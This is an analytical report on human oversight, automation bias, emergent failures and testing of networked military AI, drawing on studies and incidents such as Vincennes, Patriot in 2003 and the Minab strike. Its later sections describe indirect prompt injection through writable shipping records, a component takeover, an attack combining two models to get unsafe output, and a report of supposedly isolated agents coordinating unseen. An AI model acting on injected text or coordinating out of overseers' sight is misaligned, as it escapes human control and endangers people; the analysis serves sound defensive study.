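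These figures are averages. If the total varies between occasions with a standard deviation of seven seconds, the officer will be too late about one time in three, even without a second alarm. The time budget also starts only when the signal appears on the screen, and in this network data take 15 seconds to get there from the radar. If the interceptor was 40 seconds from impact when the radar picked up the signal, the officer has 25 seconds for 37 seconds of work.

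A faster button would save little time, because sending the order takes only four seconds. The officer takes 25 seconds to notice the warning and understand the situation, and both steps depend on what the officer was doing beforehand. Someone who had been following the track might understand the situation in five seconds instead of 15, which would leave 13 seconds to spare.

### How many machines can one person supervise?

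Robotics researchers estimate this number, called fan-out, from two measurements. Neglect time is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long an operator needs to check it and give it new instructions. The formula is:

vehicles per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a camera drone can fly unattended for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, one operator can supervise five drones (60 / 15 + 1), because the operator can attend to the other four while one flies unattended.

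The formula gives an upper limit. It assumes that drones need attention one at a time. If all five need it at once, as they might when an attack begins, the last one waits a minute. It also leaves the operator no rest, since five drones at 15 seconds each fill the whole 75-second cycle, and it omits the time needed to remember what each drone was doing. Adding ten seconds to each interaction for that reduces the limit from five drones to three (60 / 25 + 1 = 3.4).

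Neglect time also varies. A drone that can safely fly alone for a minute over open sea may need attention every 20 seconds near a crowded harbour, where one operator could handle only two drones. Drones that divide tasks among themselves need fewer instructions, but a single bad instruction then affects them all. A force should therefore use the formula to rule out impossible crew sizes, then run trials to find workable ones.

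If 20 reviewers share 1,000 recommendations an hour, each gets 50, or one every 72 seconds. This example illustrates a workload but doesn't describe a real headquarters, because the two numbers come from different settings. The 1,000 was an Army corps's goal for Maven, and the 20 was the size of the team in the comparison with 2003 that *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) repeats.

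Difficult cases also need more than the average of 72 seconds. If three of a reviewer's 50 recommendations take ten minutes each, the other 47 get about 38 seconds each. Richard and colleagues warn that, in practice, the speed of the software may determine how many items each officer monitors, whatever the size of the staff. A headquarters could prevent this by limiting the queue to what its staff can properly check. If a proper check takes three minutes, 20 people can do 400 an hour, and the other 600 recommendations should wait.

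Reports from Gaza suggest that real reviews may be much shorter. CIGI's *AI at War* cites an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, which found that Israeli personnel often approved targets from a system called Lavender in under 20 seconds, despite a reported error rate of 10%. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says the early reports that operators had only seconds are probably wrong, and attributes the system's use to the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. Neither account establishes what a reviewer could check in the time available, which matters more than the number of seconds.

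### What happens to people who only watch

People who monitor automation tend to detect its failures later, and take longer to resume the work, than people who have been doing the work themselves. This is called the out-of-the-loop effect. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, software that applies specialists' rules, then made it fail. Slower decisions after the failure were associated with poor situation awareness, the grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. People lost less situation awareness when they had kept more control.

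One experiment on navigation can't establish a general rule. Richard and colleagues also draw on a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014), which combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. It ranked the degrees within each experiment and correlated the ranks with people's results, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| What the experiments measured | Average correlation with more automation |
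|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance when people took over after a failure | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by the operators | −0.24, not statistically significant |

More automation therefore helped during routine operation but hurt when the automation failed. The benefit is more certain, because the finding on situation awareness only just reached statistical significance. Individual experiments also disagreed. The correlation between degree of automation and situation awareness was −0.84 in Endsley and Kiris's experiment but 0.60 in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), which tested 30 people. Jamieson and Skraaning would rather study complex work directly than use experiments like these to predict performance in it.

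In the meta-analysis, harm was most likely when automation moved from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action. On the coast, the classifier helps with analysis, while the pairing program helps choose an action. If this result applies here, headquarters might keep the officer in practice by having them choose the weapon unaided for a few tracks each night.

Reliability makes monitoring harder, because people pay less attention to something that rarely fails. If the pairing program makes one bad recommendation in 200 and the officer reviews 20 a night, a bad one comes up about every ten nights. On the other nights, an officer who approves everything without reading it gets the same results as one who checks each recommendation.

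Fatigue can also make people more confident in their mistakes. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports an experiment in which people looked for undersea threats with and without software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve their performance when they were alert. When they were tired, their detection rate with the software did not drop, but they became more confident in their false alarms. A supervisor who judges a night crew by its confidence may therefore trust it when its mistakes are hardest to spot.

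### Do soldiers trust software too much?

Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how often a machine is right. People can rely on a machine too much, which is automation bias, or too little, which is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves belief. Algorithm aversion can also cause deaths. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an airliner in 1988 after rejecting a correct identification by their own combat system.

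Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to identify each as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. The cadet then usually received advice, described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries, aged 25 or under with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

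In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, cadets changed their answers to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those are percentages of all trials in these rounds, including ones where the advice was right. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated rates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

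Training may explain the gap, but the experiment can't show this. The cadets also correctly identified 77% of the aircraft in practice rounds, while the public identified 52%, about what guessing would give, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores and for knowledge and experience of AI, but not for the three years between the public's test and the cadets'.

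The study also reports that both groups ignored correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it, because the cadets' total of 516 trials is close to the number of easier rounds with AI advice that 236 cadets would have had altogether. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's own answer.

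A larger experiment found that serving personnel were averse to relying on software. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a close replica of a real targeting system, according to its abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The difference was larger when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

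That result counts against the claim that soldiers always approve whatever a machine recommends. However, Shereshevsky describes a measure of how willing people are to approve recommendations, which doesn't show whether they can tell right ones from wrong ones. An officer who rejects a tenth of all recommendations at random is averse to the software but provides no useful check on it.

Other experiments have found strong effects from bad advice. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two simulations of decisions to kill in which random feedback from an AI reduced participants' accuracy by about 20%. Participants were less willing to reverse an identification of a civilian ally than of an enemy, so bad advice was more likely to prevent a strike than to cause one. For the coast, that would mean more missed drones and fewer mistaken launches.

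Expertise appears to help, though not always enough. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work. But *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. The first ten suggestions had all been right, as they might be during a new system's first quiet weeks on the coast.

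These studies don't support a single rate of automation bias for soldiers, because the results depend on the stakes, the difficulty of the task, the person's skill and the machine's recent record. The results also cover only advice that people saw. Kahn and colleagues did not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software raised no alert, and those errors let drones through on the coast.

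### Where to build in the stop

A designer can give people a chance to intervene at four points. The points that allow more time to decide come with less information. Before a machine takes off, a commander has hours to think but doesn't know what the machine will meet. Once it is in flight, people know much more but may have only seconds to act.

| Place | When communications are jammed | What stopping one part does to the others |
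|---|---|---|
| Before launch | A crew beside the machine can still hold it back; a distant commander can't withdraw permission already given | The pairing program may go on assigning tracks to a battery that is holding its fire |
| At weapon assignment | If launch needs approval, nothing launches; if it needs only the absence of a veto, the weapon launches | The agent may offer the refused track again with another weapon |
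| In flight | The order doesn't arrive, and the machine follows its preset instructions for lost contact | The battery may fire again at a target that is still flying; other drones may take over a recalled drone's tracks |
| Automatic expiry of authority | Permission still ends, because the machine has its own clock, but nobody can renew it | Other parts may count on a weapon that no longer has permission to fire |

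Weapon assignment is usually the best point for a person to make a deliberate decision, because a particular target is in view and nobody has fired yet. A person who refuses an assignment should give a reason, so that the program pairing weapons with targets can tell what to do next. If the track is a civil aircraft, the program should remove it from every weapon's list. If the target just isn't worth an interceptor, the program should leave it available to a cheaper weapon.

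Intervention in flight is the least dependable, because it needs both a communications link and time. According to Bode, reports from Ukraine indicate that some loitering munitions use force without human approval in the last stage of an attack. A weapon that can finish its attack without a link is useful against jamming, but an operator who changes their mind while the link is down cannot call it back.

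Expiry can end a permission even when the link is down. For example, the battery's permission to fire might last 60 seconds unless the command post renews it, with a renewal message sent every 20 seconds, or 1,080 messages in a six-hour watch. If one message in 20 were lost at random and a single loss ended the permission, the battery would stop 54 times per watch. Because the permission lasts 60 seconds, it ends only after three losses in a row, which should happen in about one watch in eight. Real losses come in clusters, so the true rate would be higher.

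An enemy can exploit the same rule by jamming the link for a minute to disarm the battery. A longer permission makes this harder, but it also lets the battery fire at the wrong targets for longer. The commander can keep the exception for missiles heading for the port, as in the limits set for the battery, but then a person can't remotely stop the battery from firing at them.

Parts of a network may keep operating after their connections are cut. The coastal battery has its own radar and can fight alone, so an officer who disconnects it during a fault may leave it able to fire the same missiles with less information. The weapons should therefore stop first, then the software that assigns them, and the sensors last, so that people have the best available information while they find out what went wrong. The owners should rehearse this sequence together because none of them can carry it out alone.

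### Do the proposed remedies work?

Ranking alerts by risk is meant to direct an officer's attention to the most dangerous one, but an alert can also draw attention just because it is listed first. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which researchers secretly shuffled the ranked lists that a computer gave to fingerprint examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print came first. On the coast, a good ranking would shorten the ten seconds an officer needs to notice a problem, while a bad one would delay the officer's look at the track that mattered. The designers should also rank by the consequences of an error and the time left to correct it, since a high score for "hostile" measures neither.

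Richard and colleagues found that displaying uncertainty can improve reliance on automation in some tasks. At West Point, cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when its testing was described as unfinished. Members of the public made almost no distinction between the two. The researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random, so the label gave no information about whether it was correct. The cadets' responses show that trained people will use such a display, and that a false one would mislead them most.

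Explanations have a mixed record. In the Israeli study, giving people more detailed information removed the gap between their trust in software and in human analysts. Greater acceptance of the software's recommendations is an improvement only if they are sound. Richard et al. and Kahn et al. both cite research in which explanations increased over-reliance, particularly when they were hard to follow. Some explanations merely made the recommendation seem more plausible. Kahn et al. add that people who know little about AI are especially at risk.

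An explanation helps more if the officer can check it against other information. If the explanation is "Filmed by camera drone 4, 50 seconds ago, 300 metres from the present track", the officer can see that the film may show a different object. "Matches the flight profile of a hostile drone" sounds convincing but gives the officer nothing to check.

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) proposes mandatory human checkpoints at set thresholds of escalation, which would make a person stop before approving, along with enforced reviews and records of decisions. It argues for these measures but does not test them. Kahn and colleagues cite better, though indirect, evidence that the most effective designs make people question the output and verify it independently. For example, an officer might have to record a judgement before seeing the program's. The West Point cadets all did this, so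 their experiment can't show how much it helped.

A pause also has to fit the time available. Pausing for ten seconds on each of 50 recommendations an hour takes up about eight minutes of a reviewer's time, which may be acceptable. Within the 40-second limit, the same pause would leave too little time to destroy the interceptor. Forced pauses therefore belong before launch and should never delay an order to stop.

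Training people on AI failures is promising but unproven. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes exercises in which an AI system deliberately makes mistakes and supervisors record who reports them. One of its scenarios involves operators who detect and respond to hostile military activity, and rules out running the drills during live operations because of the danger. If many operators miss the same errors, the force might change its procedure, for instance by adding a checklist. Nobody has yet shown that the drills improve performance in this scenario.

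Drills would still be worth running to measure what share of the machine's errors the officer catches. The choice between firing, holding and reviewing depends on that rate, and ordinary nights produce too few errors to estimate it. If an officer finds 15 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be between about 50% and 90%. Finding 75 of 100 narrows the range to between 65% and 83%. The drills should include missing tracks as well as wrong labels, and the force would have to repeat them after any update that changes the kind of mistake the software makes.

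## How can a network fail when each of its parts works?

Planted errors test how well an officer catches one part's mistakes, but a network can also do harm when every part does what its supplier promised. The parts may behave together in a way that none does alone, or two outputs that are each sound may conflict. An error may seem more credible as one system passes it to the next, and engineers may have connected working parts incorrectly. Real accidents usually combine several of these problems.

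### Behaviour that exists only in the assembly

Suppose the coastal radar picks up an intruder. The classifier labels it "drone", the agent in the pairing program requests film, and a camera drone takes off. The radar then picks up the camera drone. The classifier correctly labels this "drone" too, but none of its five labels means "ours". The agent therefore requests film of the camera drone, and a second one takes off to film the first. This repeats until all six camera drones are in the air, with only one filming the intruder.

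Testing each part separately would not reveal this loop. Engineers can break it by making the agent ignore any track close to a camera drone's reported position, but an intruder that flies beside a camera drone will then disappear from the officer's list.

Richard and colleagues imagine software that reorders priorities across several levels of headquarters as a battle develops. A change at one level triggers new tasks at the levels below. A unit further down sees only that its orders are different, and nobody can tell from the output whether the change came from new intelligence or from a misreading of the commander's intent.

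Agents may also form links that no designer planned. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents had exchanged messages and acted together the month before. On the coast, any data store that two parts can both write to, such as the shared list of tracks, could become such a link.

### Sound outputs that conflict

The pairing program recommends that the battery engage a slow drone eight kilometres out. Meanwhile the camera drones' planning software, still working on an earlier request for film, sends a drone to circle the same target at 100 metres, where its pictures are sharpest. The recommendation and the flight plan are both sound, but if the officer approves, the interceptor explodes beside the navy's camera drone. Neither supplier has a fault to correct, because neither contract mentions the other program. Closing the airspace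 around a target once the officer approves would prevent the accident, but someone has to be responsible for that rule.

Labels can conflict too. The classifier labels a track "light aircraft" with a score of 0.7, and the camera drones' image software labels it "drone", also with a score of 0.7. Both scores can be well calibrated, because a calibrated program is still wrong about three times in ten when it gives a score of 0.7. If the pairing program uses the latest label, the officer will see whichever one arrives last.

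An order may also be valid in itself but wrong for the plan. In an example from Richard and colleagues, an agent proposes two reassignments. One transfers a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit screening the main attacking force, an hour before the attack. Both are ordinary types of order, so a tester who sorted orders by type might group them together and check only the harmless one.

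### Errors that gain authority

Suppose the classifier labels a track "drone" with a score of 0.62, which leaves a 38% chance that the label is wrong. The battery's conversion rule turns that label into "hostile". The agent records that a hostile drone came from the north at dusk, and the next evening it uses that record to move another northern track up the list. Joint headquarters, which runs the same program for two other coasts, then reads about a pattern of attacks from the north that is based on that one uncertain label.

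A repeated report does the most damage when people mistake it for confirmation. On the night with 1,000 tracks, one sensor finds 16 attacking drones and raises 49 false alarms, so a single report has about a 25% chance of being right.

| Reports that call a track hostile | Chance that it is hostile if the reports are independent | Chance if the later reports repeat the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
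| 2 | 84% | 25% |
| 3 | 99% | 25% |

An officer who wrongly assumes that three reports are independent will be almost certain about a track that is probably harmless.

### Five steps that are each right 98% of the time

If each of five steps is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right about 90% of the time (0.98⁵ = 0.904). About 96 of every 1,000 tracks will have at least one error, although the supplier of each step can truthfully report an error rate of 2%.

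The steps' errors may not be independent if their programs were trained on similar recordings or built on the same AI model, because two programs built on one model will tend to misread the same sentence. Shared errors make the whole chain right more often than independent errors would. If all five steps failed on exactly the same tracks, the chain would be right 98% of the time.

Errors are harder to detect when they share a cause. If errors are independent, a mistake at one step usually leaves four sound steps that may contradict it, and all five go wrong together on about three tracks in a billion (0.02⁵). If half of each step's errors have a shared cause, all five go wrong together on about one track in 100. Their outputs then agree, so the officer has no contradiction to notice.

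Buying AI models from different companies may not make their errors independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The tests did not involve targeting, but a force that relies on a second model to check the first should measure how often the two fail together.

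### Faults in the wiring

The coastal classifier sends its labels as numbers: 1 for airliner, 2 for light aircraft, 3 for birds, 4 for drone and 5 for missile. The supplier upgrades it by adding "helicopter" as number 3 and moving birds, drone and missile down by one. Nobody updates the pairing program, so it displays helicopters as birds, birds as drones and drones as missiles. The classifier now sends missiles as number 6, which is not in the old list, so the program discards them.

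The new classifier is better than the old one, and the pairing program works as it did the day before. But the battery is allowed to fire at missiles without approval, so only its limits on speed and direction stop it from doing the same to drones.

### USS Vincennes: one number, two aircraft

A wiring problem of this type may have contributed to the loss of Iran Air Flight 655, which the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The cruiser shared its radar tracks with other American ships over a data link, where each object had a track number.

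*Vincennes* gave the airliner the track number 4474, while a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, gave it 4131. The software matched the two tracks as one aircraft and kept 4131, which freed 4474 for reuse. According to later reconstructions, such as Kristen Dotterway's 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, the network then gave 4474 to an American military aircraft that was descending about 110 miles away. When the captain asked what 4474 was doing, he heard that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. The cruiser's own recordings showed that the airliner was climbing.

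The software merged duplicate tracks and reused free numbers as its designers intended, but this was dangerous because people were still using the old number aloud. Reuse of the number is a later explanation for the reports of a descent. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, attributed those reports to stress and to a crew that unconsciously fitted the data to an attack it expected.

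According to the inquiry, the crew also wrongly attached a military aircraft's signal to the airliner. An operator had probably left his identification equipment pointed at the airport, where it picked up that signal. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

### Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board (2005) investigated for the Pentagon, and Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of its own inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The board warned that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes, but the two accounts agree on most of the sequence of events.

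The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at night when a battery misclassified it as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars (The Register, 2004, citing the British summary). The British inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad. In the American case, the software classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

Military aircraft carry a device that identifies them as friendly by answering a coded radio signal. The Tornado's device did not answer. The Defense Science Board found that the identification system had generally performed "very poorly" in the war, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it, since many training exercises had exposed the same weakness.

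Other radars and command aircraft could have helped identify a friendly aircraft. But the board found that the communications links and the means of matching tracks between radars were "simply not there", so a battery could be very isolated. Even its connection to its own battalion headquarters was sometimes weak. The British inquiry added that the crew's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

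**Operating mode.** Patriot ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while friendly aircraft flew some 41,000 missions. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track other aircraft. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) reports that in the F/A-18 case, an order to ready the launchers caused them to fire because the system was in automatic mode.

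The battery that fired on the Tornado did so in self-defence, and its crew had about one minute to decide. That is long for air defence, where crews often have only a couple of seconds, according to Bode (2025) in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*.

Some equipment did fail, but an identification device that doesn't respond should not by itself bring down an aircraft. The lack of response was dangerous because the classifier had already suggested that the aircraft was a missile, no other unit could correct it, and the crew's procedure was to trust the screen. Fox News reported that a Patriot also mistakenly tracked another American fighter, and that the fighter's pilot then bombed the radar.

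The U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated that 18% of Patriot's engagements were against friendly aircraft, which matches two out of eleven. Only about one in 20,000 friendly flights was engaged, so a trial with 1,000 friendly flights would probably have found nothing wrong. The share of mistaken engagements was still high because there were so many friendly aircraft and so few missiles in the sky.

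### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported in March that the United States had opened a formal investigation after a preliminary assessment found it at fault. An official quoted by KEYT said that the findings reached US Central Command in April and that the command then needed to examine failures that went back years.

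The Pentagon has not published those findings. In October it said the investigation was continuing, although its officials had spoken privately of holding the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. There was still no official explanation of the cause on 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which drew on The Atlantic. The public therefore knows about the causes mainly from officials who spoke anonymously.

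The reports agree that the target data were old. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* says Central Command used coordinates based on outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. By about 2017 walls separated it from the compound, and commercial satellite images from 2018 show a football pitch. An analyst recorded changes to the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility. These details come from a Bloomberg investigation summarised in The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*.

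The same article cites a New York Times report that targeting staff used images about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 images, unless the military's images were older or less clear than the report implies.

AI's role is less certain. Officials cited in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* said staff used Maven to prepare targets for the campaign, and that it helped cut hours of work to minutes. They said some staff relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag old or contradictory intelligence, and that nobody from the teams responsible for protecting civilians had reviewed the site. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* likewise reports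 no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself.

Another account shifts blame from the software to officials. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, although the platform for developing targets contained alerts. Both accounts could be true if the alerts covered the age of a record and staff expected Maven to find contradictions between records. The unpublished report might settle this.

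If the officials are right about the two databases, the fault at Minab was in how they were connected, and it could have happened without AI. The analyst's observation was correct and the database returned what it contained, but the correction never reached it. Speed would then have made the fault more dangerous by leaving less time for somebody to look again. The evidence does not show that an AI system caused the strike, but it does not rule out that reliance on one contributed.

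### Experiments on groups of AI agents

Researchers can examine failures between software agents more closely than failures in war, because software records every message. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven systems in which several language-model agents share tasks such as programming and mathematics. The systems failed on 41% to 87% of their tasks, but these rates cannot be used to rank them because the tasks differed between systems.

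Human experts read 150 records of such runs and sorted the failures into 14 types, with close agreement when they labelled the same records separately. The team then used a language model to help label a collection of more than 1,600 records. The 14 types fall into three groups:

- **System design.** An agent ignores its role or the task, repeats finished steps, or does not recognise when to stop.
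- **Misalignment between agents.** One agent withholds information another needs, ignores what another has sent, or proceeds on a guess without asking.
- **Checking.** The agents stop too early, or a checking agent approves work after an inadequate test.

About a third of the failures belonged to the second group. In an example from the third group, agents wrote a chess program and each completed its assigned step, but the checking agent confirmed only that the code would compile and didn't test whether it followed the rules of chess.

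These agents used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably fail less often. The failure rates are likely to change sooner than the types of failure, because even a better model cannot use information that another agent has not passed on. None of the tasks was military or involved an enemy trying to make the agents fail.

### Attacks through the links

An enemy who cannot break into the battery can still influence it through the systems that supply its data. The simplest method is a false input, such as a cheap decoy that looks like an attack drone on radar. The enemy has to deceive only the classifier, because the links carry the error to the rest of the network. The decoy then draws away the camera drones, takes up the officer's time and perhaps uses up an interceptor.

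Agents built on language models add another vulnerability, because a model may treat text it retrieves as an instruction, whereas ordinary software would treat a false database entry only as data. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The coastal agent is exposed to it because it consults shipping records that outsiders can partly write. A hostile sentence in a text field can be correctly formatted, and Richard and colleagues point out that checking an input's format or permitted range does not establish that its content is safe.

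An enemy may also take over one component. Its messages then carry valid credentials, and encryption protects them in transit but does not ensure that they are true. The damage depends on how much the other components accept without checking. On the coast, the classifier is the most valuable target because the drones, the pairing program and the battery all use its labels. Its supplier's update service needs as much protection as the classifier.

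How a network's parts are linked affects how far harm spreads. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang and colleagues made some agents in small groups unreliable and compared three arrangements: a chain, a group of equals, and a hierarchy in which one agent directed two others that could also consult each other. Performance fell by 5.5% in the hierarchy and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the other two. A supervising agent can evidently catch some errors, though an enemy would gain more by taking over the supervisor than by taking over a subordinate.

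Owners can limit what each component may change. The camera drones, for instance, should be able to report what they film but not alter the battery's limits. Owners can also prepare to disconnect one component and carry on without it. This creates a risk, because an enemy may be able to get the classifier switched off during an attack just by making the owners suspect it.

### When a network catches errors

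Supporters of networks can reply that isolation was part of the problem in these cases. The Defense Science Board wanted air-defence units to share more information and operators to have more control. With a working link, the battery that shot down the Tornado might have known that a British aircraft was returning. At Minab, the people choosing targets might have seen the analyst's note if the two databases had been connected.

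The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine proposes that AI compare data from several platforms to corroborate a target, according to Bloomberg News, which reviewed the document. Targeting experts have also suggested automatic checks against public maps that would refer anomalies to a person. After the Minab strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the function told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. Its effectiveness as a safeguard can't be judged without knowing how many it missed.

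Adding a second source reduces errors when it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose three classifiers vote on each track and each is wrong 2% of the time. With independent errors, the majority is wrong on about 0.12% of tracks. If half of each classifier's errors come from a shared cause, the majority is wrong on about 1%. The two extra classifiers then cut the error rate by about half, though the buyer may have expected them to cut it to a seventeenth.

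A disagreement must also reach someone who can act on it. In 1988 the captain of the *Sides* was watching the same aircraft as the *Vincennes* and had judged it no threat, but his judgement did not stop the launch. If alerts did appear before the Minab strike, as CNN's sources claim, the cross-check worked and people overrode it to save time. For cross-checks to be effective, an unresolved disagreement has to delay the weapon, and the force has to accept that some targets will escape while someone checks. An incoming missile may leave no time for a person to check, in which case the decision would have to depend on two sensors alone.

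On the coast, the best cross-check is the battery's own small radar, which is already in place. It scans from another position and does not use the classifier's labels. If the pairing program recommends a target where that radar should detect an object but doesn't, the battery can hold fire until the officer has looked. This would catch a false track, an old position or a wrong number, but not gulls labelled as drones, because the small radar would detect the gulls too.

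## Can a network of AI systems be tested well enough to be trusted?

No supplier on the coast would discover in its own tests that the camera drones can end up filming one another. Trials of the whole network could reveal this loop, but they are slow and expensive. Testers therefore mostly test single parts, which is sound only if the parts behave much the same once they are joined.

### Parts first, then the joins

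Testers usually test each component on its own, then test the assembled system only for what connecting the components adds. The air force might run its classifier on 10,000 recorded tracks and count how often each label is right. When engineers later connect the classifier to the pairing program, they check that the labels arrive on time and that the program reads them correctly, but they don't repeat the earlier runs.

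Testing each part alone saves a great deal of work, but it works only if each part behaves the same way in the network and testers know in advance how the parts will affect one another. With conventional software, a written specification of each interface helps meet both conditions, because it fixes what a part will receive and send.

Richard and colleagues argue that AI agents weaken both. An agent in a network receives messages that another agent has just written, and these may be unlike anything in its tests. Agents also decide during a task what to ask for and what to pass on, so testers have no complete list of the connections to try.

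In an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), an attacker got unsafe results 43% of the time by combining two AI models, though each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. This shows that good results for two models tested separately can be a poor guide to how they behave together. The attacker combined the models deliberately, so the 43% figure is not an estimate of how often agents in a command post would go wrong.

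In the coastal network, ordinary testing works well for the link from the radar to the classifier, because the format is fixed and neither part chooses its inputs. It works much less well for the agent in the pairing program. A force with a limited budget could use most of its whole-network trials to test the agent's links.

### The August 2026 review

Richard and colleagues read 26 documents on testing AI and autonomous systems, mainly from American, British and NATO defence organisations, and extracted 240 distinct testing practices. The practices cover eight aspects of a system, including performance, security, safety and working with people. They apply at three stages: testing a component, testing the integrated system, and monitoring it in service.

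For each practice, the team asked what testers assume about the system under test. The team identified eight assumptions in four groups and judged that agents weaken all of them. The examples in the table are from the invented coastal network.

| Group | What testers assume | How the assumption could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can divide the possible behaviour into classes and sample each class | Two recommendations look alike, but one uses the port's last interceptor |
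| Specifiability | They can specify the inputs | The agent opens a shipping database that was not in the tests |
| Specifiability | The set of connected systems stays fixed | Headquarters gives the agent a weather tool after approval |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | The agent remembers the previous trial |
| Stability | Results remain valid until someone declares a change | The agent's stored notes alter its behaviour, but its version number stays the same |
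| Stability | The objective stays fixed | The agent begins to favour tracks that are easy to film |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a reliable guide to the whole | The network treats its own camera drones as intruders |
| Supervisability | An operator has the understanding, authority and time to intervene | The officer has time for only the first few entries on the list |

The review is organised around the assurance case, which uses evidence and a structured argument to support a claim that a system is acceptable for a stated use. On the coast, the claim might be that the pairing program recommends firing at fewer than one in 1,000 civil aircraft. The evidence would be a set of trials, and the argument would explain why the trials resemble real nights closely enough to support the claim.

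Richard and colleagues locate the weakness in the reasoning that connects test results to the claim they are meant to support. A force may have a precise claim and many test results but no good reason to think the results apply to the network it is about to use. It can then meet every procedural requirement and still know little about how the network will behave.

One paper concludes that published methods can't support a broad claim about how a whole network of agents will behave. It proposes ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support.

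| Claim | Possible evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is reliable in a named role under stated conditions | Scenarios sampled from those conditions | An enemy can create other conditions |
| Testers can recognise an unsafe plan even when its final answer looks right | Checks on each recorded step | Open-ended reasoning often has no agreed right answer |
| Software checks high-consequence actions before they happen | Formal rules and proofs | Many mission goals are too vague to write as rules |
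| Testers can tell a real change from ordinary variation | Many runs from the same starting point | A good average can hide unstable cases |
| They can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was justified | Logs, replays and controlled changes to memory | Logs show what the agent used, not what caused the change |
| Corrections reach every part that relied on the error, in time | Tests that withdraw a stored fact and trace its effects | Harm can occur before the last copy changes |
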